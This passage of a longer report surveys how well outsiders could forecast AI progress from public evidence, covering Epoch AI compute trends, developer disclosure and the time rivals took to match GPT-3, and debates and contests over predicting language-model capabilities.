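| Epoch AI, 2022, large-scale: doubling every 9.9 months | 3 × 10^24 |
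| Epoch AI, 2022, regular-scale: doubling every 5.7 months | 2 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, 2024: 4 times a year | 1 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, 2024: 5 times a year | 3 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A forecaster who followed the 2022 analysis and applied its trend for large-scale models would have expected about a sixth of that. The trend for ordinary models would have given a much closer figure, although forecasters had no good reason to prefer it at the time. This comparison is rough because Epoch AI rates its GPT-4 estimate as speculative, a label that allows for an error of up to a factor of about 31 in either direction.

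The 2022 analysis described the published record fairly. The largest dense model described by the end of 2021 was Megatron-Turing NLG, announced that October, and the 6ND rule puts its training compute at 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 2.3 times a year would have given about 10^24 FLOP by that month, and growth of four times a year would have given 2 × 10^24. The slower rate fit the published record until developers reported larger runs.

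The 2024 rates were an unfair test of what could have been forecast, because the data behind them already included GPT-4. Epoch AI checked what a forecaster could have found using only data from 2010 to June 2020. In that data, training compute grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives about 8 × 10^24 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023. A forecaster in 2020 could therefore have found the right order of magnitude from public evidence, but with a nearly tenfold range.

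Language models alone were also a misleading guide to the growth of training compute. After 2017, the compute used to train notable language models grew about 9.5-fold a year, because they started small and were catching up with the largest systems in other fields. Epoch AI estimates that they caught up around mid-2020, close to GPT-3's release, though the change in trend could lie anywhere from April 2019 to December 2021. From then on, compute for the ten largest language models grew about fivefold a year. Extrapolating the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would have greatly overestimated the compute of later models.

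Later work has kept the same overall growth rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the database had more than 3,700 models by November 2026, though many would not have met the 2022 notability criteria.

Compilations now include more models whose developers have not published a compute figure. Where details of the training run are scarce, Epoch AI may estimate compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, the researchers fit a curve of score against compute using models with known compute, then read off the compute that corresponds to the new model's scores. This allows them to include some closed models, but it assumes that developers get similar results from similar compute. Chinchilla would have broken that assumption in 2022, since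 a curve fitted to models like Gopher would have made its training run look much larger than it was. Epoch AI reduces the problem by fitting the curve to models of similar efficiency, and it advises excluding these estimates from any study of how scores rise with compute.

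## What developers disclosed, and how long rivals took to match GPT-3

Epoch AI could add a model to its dataset only if the developer had published enough about it, and developers differed in what they published. Around the start of 2023, Ben Cottier of the research organisation Rethink Priorities studied what the developers of nine large language models had made public and how much this had helped competitors. He also measured how long other organisations took to build a model like GPT-3.

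### What developers published

Developers almost always described the network's design and its hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose themselves, such as the number of layers or the learning rate. They published everything else much less often. The ranges in the table are Cottier's 90 per cent intervals.

| Item | Developers' practice | Cottier's estimate of its value to rivals |
|---|---|---|
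| Design and hyperparameters | almost always published | saves 8% of the compute cost of replicating GPT-3 (1% to 20%) |
| Training code | published for four of nine models | GPT-3's code would have saved EleutherAI two months (one to six) and Meta two weeks (one to six) |
| Training data | published in full for one of nine | the lack of a ready dataset cost EleutherAI four weeks (one to ten) |
| Weights | no GPT-3-like model before May 2022 | little help in training more advanced models |

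These estimates rest heavily on Cottier's judgement and on conversations with people who had trained large models. He expected published code to help less than people might think, because every company has somewhat different hardware and must design its training around that hardware. Hyperparameters are easier to copy. EleutherAI took most of the settings for its 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-NeoX-20B, from the GPT-3 paper because it could not afford to test its own.

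Cottier thought that developers kept publishing designs and hyperparameters partly out of habit and partly to recruit, since good researchers want colleagues elsewhere to check and admire their work. This helped outsiders, who can calculate a parameter count from a network's dimensions. Commercial motives explain some other choices. Nvidia published the code for its Megatron language model, which encourages people to train on Nvidia's chips, but did not release the weights.

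Developers disclosed chips and running times less consistently. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3's total compute and the type of chip, but anyone estimating the running time or energy use had to guess the chip's speed. *Carbontracker* (2020), which appeared two months later, assumed the fastest version of the chip, working at its full 130 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a single chip would need 77 years to do the work. Patterson and colleagues later listed a measured speed of 24.6 trillion, which raises the time to about 400 years. *Carbontracker*'s estimate was therefore about five times too low, even though it used the correct compute figure.

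### GPT-2's staged release

Before GPT-3, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI announced that it would withhold the dataset, training code and full weights because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. According to MIT Technology Review, some researchers thought this was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

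In May 2019 OpenAI described its plan as a staged release, meaning it would publish a family of models from small to large and study the effects of each before releasing the next. It had released a model with 124 million parameters, 8 per cent of the full size, in February. It released one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI had originally given the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million, and later corrected them.

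By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, although nobody had publicly released a model of its full size. OpenAI said these conversations were difficult because they involved proprietary systems and it was often unclear whom to ask. Some developers deliberately limited what they released. The Israeli start-up AI21 Labs, for example, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator, to match the sizes already available.

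OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2 because it thought the full model added little risk, and its rivals' progress had little to do with the decision. A Cornell University survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version. OpenAI also said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

### A supercomputer, a paper and an API

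On 19 May 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer that it had built exclusively for OpenAI. Sam Altman said in the announcement that "larger-scale systems are an important component in training more powerful models". Microsoft also named its own 17-billion-parameter Turing model as the largest publicly available language model. Less than two weeks later, as TechTalks noted, the GPT-3 paper described a model ten times that size.

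The machine was a good clue to OpenAI's intentions, but its role in training GPT-3 is still unclear. Patterson and colleagues list 10,000 chips for GPT-3's training run, the same number as in Microsoft's announcement, but do not include the chip count among the figures that OpenAI measured for them. They may have taken it from the announcement, in which case the match is not evidence of how many chips the run used.

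On 11 June OpenAI opened a private trial of its API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. The income would help pay for research, few organisations could afford to run such large models anyway, and the company could cut off users who misused the service, whereas it could not withdraw weights once people had downloaded them.

Outsiders using an API could not be sure which model they were testing. OpenAI wrote that its API ran models from the GPT-3 family and that the company was constantly upgrading its technology. Researchers at Meta later tried and failed to reproduce GPT-3's published score on MultiRC, a reading test, through the API. They suspected OpenAI had run the test differently. When they compared models on detecting hate speech, they thought the API might have added safety controls that the original model lacked.

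AI21 Labs and the Chinese company Inspur also sold or offered access to their largest models in this way. Like OpenAI, both published a parameter count.

### Meta's logbook

Meta disclosed more about a large training run than any other developer did before 2023. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) described a family of models built to match GPT-3. Meta let anyone download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters. It gave the weights of the largest, OPT-175B, to researchers who applied, and published its training code and the engineers' daily logbook.

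Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each reaching up to 147 trillion operations per second. Over two months, its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures and replaced more than 100 machines. They estimated that the run also restarted automatically more than 70 times. When the loss shot up, they went back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lowered the learning rate. They also tried a simpler training algorithm partway through but abandoned it when progress stalled.

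Meta planned the learning-rate schedule for 300 billion tokens, which is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule, the same as GPT-3. At the chips' peak speed, this would take 25 days. An outsider estimating compute from only the number of chips, their speed and the two-month training period would have calculated 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP, 2.4 times the planned amount, because the machines spent much of that period idle or repeating lost work.

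The same paper puts the text collection at 180 billion tokens, so the model must have been trained on some of it more than once. Using that figure in the 6ND rule would have underestimated the training compute by 40 per cent.

Few developers had written about such problems. Zhang and colleagues thought others left them out because nobody could afford to test whether each emergency change had helped. This made large runs look easier to outsiders than they were. Zhang and colleagues estimated that the final run emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that the total was about twice that with trial runs and downtime included.

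On average, OPT-175B performed about as well as GPT-3 when the prompt included no examples, and somewhat worse on some tests when it included some. Zhang and colleagues also questioned GPT-3's reported near-random scores on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Their models did better at every size, and they found OpenAI's scores hard to believe for a test with only two possible answers. GPT-3's poor scores may therefore have come partly from how OpenAI ran the test.

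### Large parameter counts from small training runs

Most developers of dense models kept their weights private but advertised their parameter counts, and the largest counts belonged to sparse models. A month after GPT-3 appeared, *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) described a sparse Google translation model with 600 billion parameters. Google trained it in four days on 2,048 processor cores, or 22 core-years. Google's best dense translation model had 2.3 billion parameters but took six weeks on the same number of cores, or 235.5 core-years. The sparse model had 260 times as many parameters, used less than a tenth as much compute and translated better.

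Adding experts requires little extra compute, because each token still uses at most two in a layer. When Lepikhin and colleagues enlarged their model 16-fold, from 37.5 billion to 600 billion parameters, training compute rose only 3.6-fold. Patterson and colleagues put the larger model's training compute at 1.33 × 10^22 FLOP, about 4 per cent of GPT-3's.

Fedus and colleagues at least put "sparsity" in the title of their paper on Google's trillion-parameter Switch Transformer. Press reports often dropped the distinction between sparse and dense models. In mid-2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, which Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony* called "a full ten times larger" than GPT-3. The article mentioned that the developers had used a mixture-of-experts method, but readers needed to know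 that such a model uses only some of its parameters for each input.

The following year Tsinghua KEG, a research group at Tsinghua University that had worked on Wu Dao, explained that the developers had reached the number by extending a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts. If each token used one expert, about 4.8 billion parameters were active at a time, less than 3 per cent of GPT-3's. By the 6ND rule, Wu Dao 2.0 would have needed about 11 trillion training tokens to use as much compute as GPT-3. That is nearly eight times as many as Chinchilla used, and very unlikely for a model released three months after the previous version.

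The group's next project is better evidence of how much compute it could obtain. In December 2021 it decided to train GLM-130B, a dense model in Chinese and English, but could not find an organisation willing to sponsor the project and give the result away. Its first attempts failed because of broken hardware, software faults and unstable training. In April 2022 the start-up Zhipu.AI offered computers, and the run began on 6 May on 96 servers with eight A100 chips each. By 3 July the model had processed 400 billion tokens, which works out to 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, almost exactly GPT-3's total. Researchers who had helped to build a model "ten times larger" than GPT-3 had needed another year and a sponsor to match the compute used to train GPT-3.

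A dense model's parameter count could also mislead. In 2021, Huawei and its partners published PanGu-α, a dense Chinese model with 207 billion parameters. Cottier estimated that its training used 5 × 10^22 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute and enough for only 40 billion tokens. He was 90 per cent confident that PanGu-α was clearly less capable than GPT-3, despite its greater size.

### How quickly rivals caught up

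Cottier therefore judged models mainly by performance. He called a model GPT-3-like if it had a similar design and performed comparably or better, and he searched for every such model announced by 1 September 2022. He found 13, counting GPT-3 itself, so 12 came from other developers.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion |
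| LaMDA-PT | Google | September 2021 | 137 billion |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | October 2021 | 245 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | December 2021 | 260 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion |
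| BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | July 2022 | 176 billion |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | 130 billion |

The first rival on Cottier's list, the largest version of Naver's HyperCLOVA, appeared about 12 months after GPT-3. He thought it only 50 per cent likely to be as capable as GPT-3. Naver had released little information on it, and estimates of its training compute ranged from 5 × 10^22 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. Cottier also kept LaMDA-PT on the list, though he wrote that it was probably worse overall. The Chinese models are hard to compare with GPT-3 because they worked mainly in Chinese. A stricter list would start with Jurassic-1-Jumbo, about 15 months after GPT-3.

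Announcements also lagged behind training. DeepMind finished training Gopher in December 2020, a year before announcing it, so one competitor had matched GPT-3 in seven months without outsiders knowing.

OPT-175B came about 23 months after GPT-3. Cottier counted it as the first successful replication because Meta had set out to copy GPT-3, while other developers had mostly aimed to build a strong model of their own. He knew of very few other deliberate attempts, none of them successful. The gap therefore shows how long it was before someone both wanted a copy and published one. It is a poor guide to how long the work takes, which for Meta was about 78 days from the start of the project to the finished model.

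The delays seem to have depended a good deal on how much attention each company paid to language models. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that the lab was already scaling up its language models before GPT-3, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google was slower, despite having the money and chips. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google could have built an equivalent before OpenAI but might not have considered it a priority. Cottier estimated that Google took 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. He concluded that drawing attention to a result could spread it as effectively as publishing the details, and that excitement over GPT-3's API had sped up its rivals.

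The weights of GPT-3-like models spread more slowly than the ability to train them. Until OPT-175B, researchers outside the companies could not obtain the weights of any such model. Tsinghua announced that GLM-130B's weights were publicly available, but in October 2022 Cottier found that people had to apply for them. In mid-November he was still 90 per cent confident that nobody could simply download a model clearly better than GPT-3.

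### What a copy of GPT-3 cost

Cottier priced a training run from its compute, the rental price of a chip's work, any discount, and utilization:

cost = training compute × rental price per operation × discount factor ÷ utilization

The discount factor is 1 for a customer who rents chips by the hour. Cottier assumed 0.3 for a company that owns its chips. These were his estimates, with 90 per cent intervals:

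| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT-175B (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5 million to $33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5 million to $2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million ($15 million to $130 million) | $6 million ($4 million to $10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Project length | 92 days | 78 days |

The cost estimate for OPT-175B can be checked with simple arithmetic. Cottier gives a price of about $0.0026 for 10^15 operations on a rented A100 at full speed, so GPT-3's compute would cost about $820,000. Meta's chips reached 147 trillion of a possible 312 trillion operations per second, or 47 per cent, which raises the cost to about $1.7 million with no discount on the rental price. The range for GPT-3 is much wider because OpenAI had published less about the run, and the $5 million that Branwen quoted in 2020 lies at the lower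 end of that range. OPT-175B was cheaper mainly because the A100 could do up to six times as much work as the older V100 for a similar rental price.

By the time of Cottier's study, DeepMind's work on Chinchilla had implied that a developer could also save compute by training a smaller model on more text, but that work became public only in March 2022.

Cottier then asked how much a skilled team could save. A developer with $1 million to spend on GPT-3's compute would need 50 per cent utilization, its own chips and so few failed experiments that the final run used half of its total compute. He thought only the top laboratories could manage this. With $10 million, a team could get by with 30 per cent utilization, a modest rental discount and experiments that used four times as much compute as the final run. He thought four people with a combined two years of full-time experience with billion-parameter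 models could do this, given the money. He was 70 per cent confident in these estimates, to within a factor of two in the budgets and the required talent.

### Unable or unwilling

Cottier inferred from these costs and the list of developers that the price of compute was the main barrier to producing a GPT-3-like model. He was 85 per cent confident that no academic group, very small company, independent collective or in-house state laboratory had replicated GPT-3 on its own. BLOOM and GLM-130B came from groups with academic members, but both needed outside support. French state agencies gave BLOOM a compute grant worth about $3.4 million.

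Cottier's clearest example was EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that set out to replicate GPT-3 and started work on its training code in December 2020. But the model it released in February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B, had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. He concluded that EleutherAI had not been able to replicate GPT-3 by then. A participant in the project replied that the group could have trained a 175-billion-parameter model and had chosen not to.

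The reply is right about the gap in the argument, because both explanations are consistent with nobody having built the model. EleutherAI had also said it stopped at 20 billion parameters so the model could run on a single GPU. Most of the people it wanted to help could not have used a copy of GPT-3.

However, training a 175-billion-parameter model is easier than matching GPT-3. Cottier estimated that GPT-NeoX-20B took 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about 30 per cent of GPT-3's compute. The same compute would have trained a 175-billion-parameter model on only 89 billion tokens. That model, like PanGu-α, would have been as large as GPT-3 but trained much less. To replicate GPT-3 in Cottier's sense, EleutherAI would have needed more than three times the compute it used.

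Whether it could have obtained that much depended on its sponsor, the cloud company CoreWeave, which supplied the chips for free. Cottier had no evidence that CoreWeave would have refused, but the participant's reply does not show that it would have agreed. Tsinghua's experience suggests that such support could be hard to find in early 2022, and that a group that lacked the means could gain them within weeks of finding a sponsor.

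The evidence for a compute barrier is good for Tsinghua, which reported one itself, and weaker for EleutherAI. A compute barrier does not explain Google's delay. Cottier acknowledged that the incentive to build a model to match GPT-3 was hard to measure. His dates work best as upper limits on when each developer became able to build one, since a developer may have had that ability long before it announced a model.

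### The forecast that developers would disclose less

Cottier was 70 per cent confident that, in every year until AI transformed society, the three leading language model developers (at the time Google, DeepMind and OpenAI) would on average publish less than they did in 2022. He thought that developers would become more protective of their technical lead and commercial secrets as models became more valuable, and that fear of misuse and regulation would also lead them to publish less. He was less sure about Google, which had published the weights of T5 and Switch Transformer but withheld those of LaMDA and PaLM.

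He also expected a reaction against this. He was 70 per cent confident that, for at least five years, some developer would stay no more than a year behind the best models and deliberately share its own models.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the parameter count, the training compute and the details of the data. OpenAI also withheld the model's design and hyperparameters, which developers had almost always published before. *Astronomia ex machina* (2022, later updated), a review of neural networks in astronomy, explains in a footnote that it estimates the carbon footprint of GPT-3 and PaLM but not of GPT-4 because OpenAI disclosed nothing about the training.

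A broader measure shows that disclosure did not decline every year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly scoring of AI developers, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the 2024 edition had reported an improvement. Developers still tended to report how capable their models were, but disclosed less about their methods and whether test questions had appeared in the training data. The index is an imperfect test of Cottier's forecast because it averages over many more than three companies and did not exist in 2022, his baseline year.

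His second forecast has also held so far. Meta continued to publish the weights of its Llama models, and pressure from the Chinese company DeepSeek led OpenAI's chief executive to admit to having been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing (Fortune, 2025). In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The same week, it released its flagship model, GPT-5, without disclosing its parameter count.

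## Forecasts of capability made from public evidence of scale

Forecasting what a model would be able to do meant predicting its loss from its training compute, then predicting its abilities from that loss. Scaling laws had made the first step fairly routine by 2020. There was no formula for the second, and people who agreed about the loss often disagreed about which abilities, such as passing an exam or writing working code, the model would have.

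Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* gives an example of the difficulty, in which a change that barely shows on a loss curve removes a glaring mistake. In one sentence, Janelle eats some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random will be wrong half the time, and any reader will notice, but the extra loss is only one bit. (Loss is in bits when the logarithm has base 2, and one bit is 0.69 of the natural-log units used so far.) Spread over the sentence's 73 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character, while Branwen put the gap between language models and people at more than 0.4.

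### The case for continued gains

Branwen argued that a model that already knows spelling, vocabulary and grammar can lower its loss further only by predicting words that depend on facts, on reasoning, or on what a character in a story believes. A model that predicted text as well as people do would therefore need much of what people know. Branwen had never found this convincing as a forecast, because a model might need more text than exists, or use up its capacity on surface patterns and never learn facts or reasoning.

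GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because its new abilities appeared at a price a company could afford. Branwen's essay compares a loss of 3.3 for GPT-2 with 1.73 for GPT-3 and calls this a halving. By the same formula, a thousand times more compute would lower the loss to 1.24, a further fall of 28 per cent. The comparison between GPT-2 and GPT-3 seems to mix units, since 3.3 is in bits and 1.73 is in natural-log units. In matching units GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so GPT-3 lowered it by only about a quarter, though this estimate is rough because the two figures come from different test text. The correction makes Branwen's case slightly stronger, because if a fall of a quarter separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, a further 28 per cent might bring changes just as large.

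Branwen did not claim to know what those changes would be, and knew of nobody who did. The essay makes one forecast about a named benchmark. Judging by eye from the graphs, Branwen expected models to solve tests such as WinoGrande, in which a model works out what a pronoun refers to, by the time they reached ten trillion parameters. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives WinoGrande scores of 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 81.6 per cent for GPT-3.5, but no parameter count, so outsiders cannot use these scores to check the forecast.

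### The case for disappointment

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had found the GPT-3 paper dull, responded to the enthusiasts in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), a draft written in July and published unfinished in November. The post breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four claims: loss will keep falling with more compute and data, it may fall all the way to the limit set by the unpredictability of text, a model at that limit would have a large share of human abilities, and each affordable increase in compute will make models noticeably smarter.

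The draft accepts the first three claims and disputes the last. If a real gain in intelligence takes ten times the compute, developers will soon achieve it, but if it takes 10^100 times, the theory is correct but doesn't help forecasters.

Much of the evidence that GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2 came from prompting the models, which nostalgebraist thought was a bad way to measure ability. A prompt tests whether the model can guess which task the tester has in mind, as well as whether it can do the task. Larger models improve at both, so a rising score may overstate the gain in ability. Brown and colleagues had compared GPT-3 with BERT-Large, a Google model about 500 times smaller that had received extra training on each task. The two models scored about the same on most tasks. Either prompting failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do, or making a model 500 times larger had improved it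 very little.

There were hints at the time that a poor prompt could hide much of a model's ability. In a comment on the draft, the pseudonymous writer janus reported asking GPT-3 to sort lists of five numbers. It succeeded 28 per cent of the time with a plain description of the task, 50 per cent with ten solved examples, and 76 per cent with no examples but a prompt that looked like programming documentation. An outsider who tried only the plain description would have underestimated its accuracy on this task by a factor of nearly three.

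The draft also gives a reason to expect slow, even progress. Loss is highest where the model gives the right token a very low probability, so training focuses on whatever the model does worst. A model with more capacity therefore becomes passable at everything before it becomes excellent at anything. This matched nostalgebraist's experience of running a Tumblr bot on successively larger models, from 774 million to 6.1 billion parameters. The bot had written more than 80,000 posts, and nostalgebraist could not name one new skill it had gained from any upgrade. This is one reader's impression, and GPT-3 was 29 times larger than the last of those models. But nostalgebraist had also tried GPT-3 and saw only longer coherent passages between the same kinds of nonsense.

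How sudden an improvement looks can also depend on how one measures it. Henighan and colleagues had reported that models with about 100 million parameters named George Washington whichever president they were asked for, and that models needed about 3 billion to get the order right. nostalgebraist instead gave the GPT-2 models a dated list of presidents and looked at the probability they assigned to each next name. The smaller models often had the right name among their ten most likely guesses, though not first. The apparent stage of learning was partly a result of counting only the top answer.

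The blogger had backed away from some of this by the time the draft appeared. In a note added in November, the blogger conceded that scores on two tasks in early BIG-Bench results jumped at around 100 billion parameters.

The draft's forecasts had mixed results. It predicted that GPT-4 would still lose track of who was dead in a story, only less often, and OpenAI did report that GPT-4 invented facts and made reasoning errors. It also predicted that larger models would not be smarter than GPT-3 in any new way, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. GPT-4 scored in about the top 10 per cent of candidates on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in about the bottom 10 per cent. Greater reliability might account for part of that jump, but the result still seems better than the draft predicted.

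### Whether GPT-3 broke the trend

In November 2021 Branwen argued about the same gap between loss and abilities with people who expected AI to progress gradually. One of them had plotted the best published results on the Penn Treebank, a test of predicting words in newspaper text, and GPT-3 was only modestly ahead of the trend. This person estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same score in one or two more years, and thought OpenAI had mainly been the first to use so much compute on a language model.

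Branwen replied that the score was precise but answered the wrong question. Branwen argued that a model at 0.80 bits per character was useful, one at 0.90 was largely useless and one at 0.95 was a toy, and that nobody could have known this from the trend line. Branwen asked for the name of anyone who had written in 2018 that a model would start to learn tasks from examples at a given size. The other side admitted that it knew of no one, but thought this was a much more specific demand than forecasting the trend.

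The gradualists also argued that a failure to predict something counts against a theory only if its supporters had tried to predict it, and that few people had written down any forecasts. They found it suspicious that the quantities said to jump were always the ones that were hard to measure. Where researchers had measured something closer to quality, it had improved smoothly. In Google's work on the chatbot Meena, for example, people's ratings of the replies rose almost in a straight line as the loss fell.

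Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected gradual progress, offered to make predictions about benchmark scores and revenue. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected abrupt changes and sided with Branwen, replied that the important milestones were hard to bet on because they were hard to define even afterwards.

The estimate of one or two years is plausible for the test loss. Later events can't confirm it, because the companies that matched GPT-3 over the following two years were partly responding to GPT-3. The estimate is also little use for predicting abilities unless scores on actual tasks follow the loss, which outsiders could check.

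### Fitting benchmark scores to loss

Lukas Finnveden had tried this a year earlier in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). He took the published scores of the eight GPT-3 models, sorted the tests into 11 categories, rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 the best possible score, and plotted them against loss. He used loss rather than model size because all eight models were trained on the same number of tokens, which was inefficient for the small ones.

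Most categories improved roughly linearly and at similar rates. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling letters, and ANLI, a set of questions people wrote to fool language models. On arithmetic and unscrambling, scores stayed flat for the smaller models and then rose quickly. Finnveden thought these tasks were so narrow that once a model began to learn them, it would soon do them reliably.

Extending the lines was harder, because scores have to level off before they reach the maximum and Finnveden had too few points past the halfway mark to tell where that would happen. He drew both straight lines and S-shaped curves, and thought that few of the benchmarks would be solved within the next hundredfold increase in compute.

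In 2023 Finnveden redrew the graph using DeepMind's formula for loss and added GPT-4, using Epoch AI's speculative estimate of its compute. OpenAI had published comparable scores for only four of the benchmarks. GPT-4 did better than the trend on school science questions, worse on a pronoun test and on a reading test that involves arithmetic, and matched the trend on average. The average result is encouraging for the method, although Finnveden would have expected GPT-4 to do somewhat better than the trend because OpenAI had three years to improve its techniques.

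Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) is a larger test, covering 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. Epoch AI fitted curves to the smaller models only, then checked them against the larger ones. Forecasts of overall benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points on average. That error is nearly as large as Chinchilla's lead over Gopher on MMLU, but much smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. Forecasts for individual tasks were less reliable. More than half were within 10 per cent, but a few missed by far more. Curves fitted only to models that scored poorly also failed to predict steep rises.

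### Abilities that appear suddenly

Those steep rises became a research topic in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. If many abilities behaved like this, outsiders could use public evidence about scale to predict that new abilities would appear, but not which ones.

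A calculation that janus had posted under nostalgebraist's draft suggests one cause. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single fatal mistake ruins it. The table shows how the chance of finishing depends on the chance of getting each step right.

| Each step right | All 100 steps right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

A modest improvement at each step of a task turns a model that never succeeds into one that usually does. janus saw this as a reason to expect sudden gains in what people could use models for, even if the models improved smoothly.

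In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued instead that most sudden abilities came from the scoring. Researchers often gave a model credit only for an exactly correct answer, so years of steady improvement in the individual steps would leave its score at zero. When the Stanford group rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct digits, the jump became a gradual rise. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two strict ways of scoring.

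Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching could hide gradual gains on long answers, but pointed out that jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks. The Stanford group replied that multiple-choice grading is also all-or-nothing, and that scores based on the probability the model gave each option rose more smoothly.

The Stanford argument helps a forecaster who has the right data, but the jump is still real for anyone who needs the whole task done. Predicting it requires knowing how reliable each step is and how reliable it has to be. nostalgebraist, replying to janus, noted that writing a page of text also takes hundreds of steps and yet improves smoothly. Even small models get nearly every word acceptable, and one odd word doesn't ruin the page. A jump appears only where growth in scale moves a model's per-step reliability through the critical range for the task.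 Outsiders could read token probabilities from some released models, as nostalgebraist had done, but published papers mostly gave final scores.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a public test of how well people could forecast abilities. Some 60 to 70 forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best published score on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. They gave probability distributions, so Steinhardt could also check whether they knew how unsure to be. These were the first results:

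| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition mathematics problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2, recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters missed by 38 points on MATH and 10 on MMLU, and both results fell outside their 90 per cent ranges. They expected the MATH record, which stood at 6.9 per cent when they began, to rise by about 6 points in a year, but it rose by 43. Progress on the altered images was slower than they expected.

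The size of the MATH miss was partly luck. Google published Minerva, the model that scored 50.3 per cent, on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. Until then the record was about 7 per cent. If Google had waited one more day, the forecasters would have been about 6 points too optimistic. Because a single published result decided the outcome, it depended on what labs disclosed as well as on what their models could do.

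Minerva also shows why evidence about scale was a poor guide to progress on MATH. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had reported that accuracy rose very slowly with model size, and concluded that real progress would need better methods. To build Minerva, Google trained PaLM, a very large model, further on mathematical text. It then had the model write out its working and took the most common answer from many attempts. A forecaster in 2021 who extrapolated from model size alone would have missed nearly all of the resulting gain in accuracy.

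The forecasters expected a score of 57.1 per cent on MMLU by June 2022, but when they made the forecast, DeepMind had already trained but not yet announced Gopher, which scored 60.0. The eventual record was almost exactly Chinchilla's score.

Small prizes don't seem to explain the errors. Steinhardt separately paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a forecast of MATH in 2026. The score reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution some forecasters could enter, but that limit did not apply to Samotsvety. Steinhardt had been surprised in 2021 that the contestants expected more than 50 per cent on MATH by 2025, and suspected that most researchers would have done worse than the contestants.

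Forecasters who reasoned from recent papers did better in the next round. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June, adding up the gains he expected from Chinchilla's way of training, more mathematical data and better prompting. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters again predicted much too low a score on MMLU, where GPT-4 set the record with 86.4 per cent. One participant had not forecast MMLU because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

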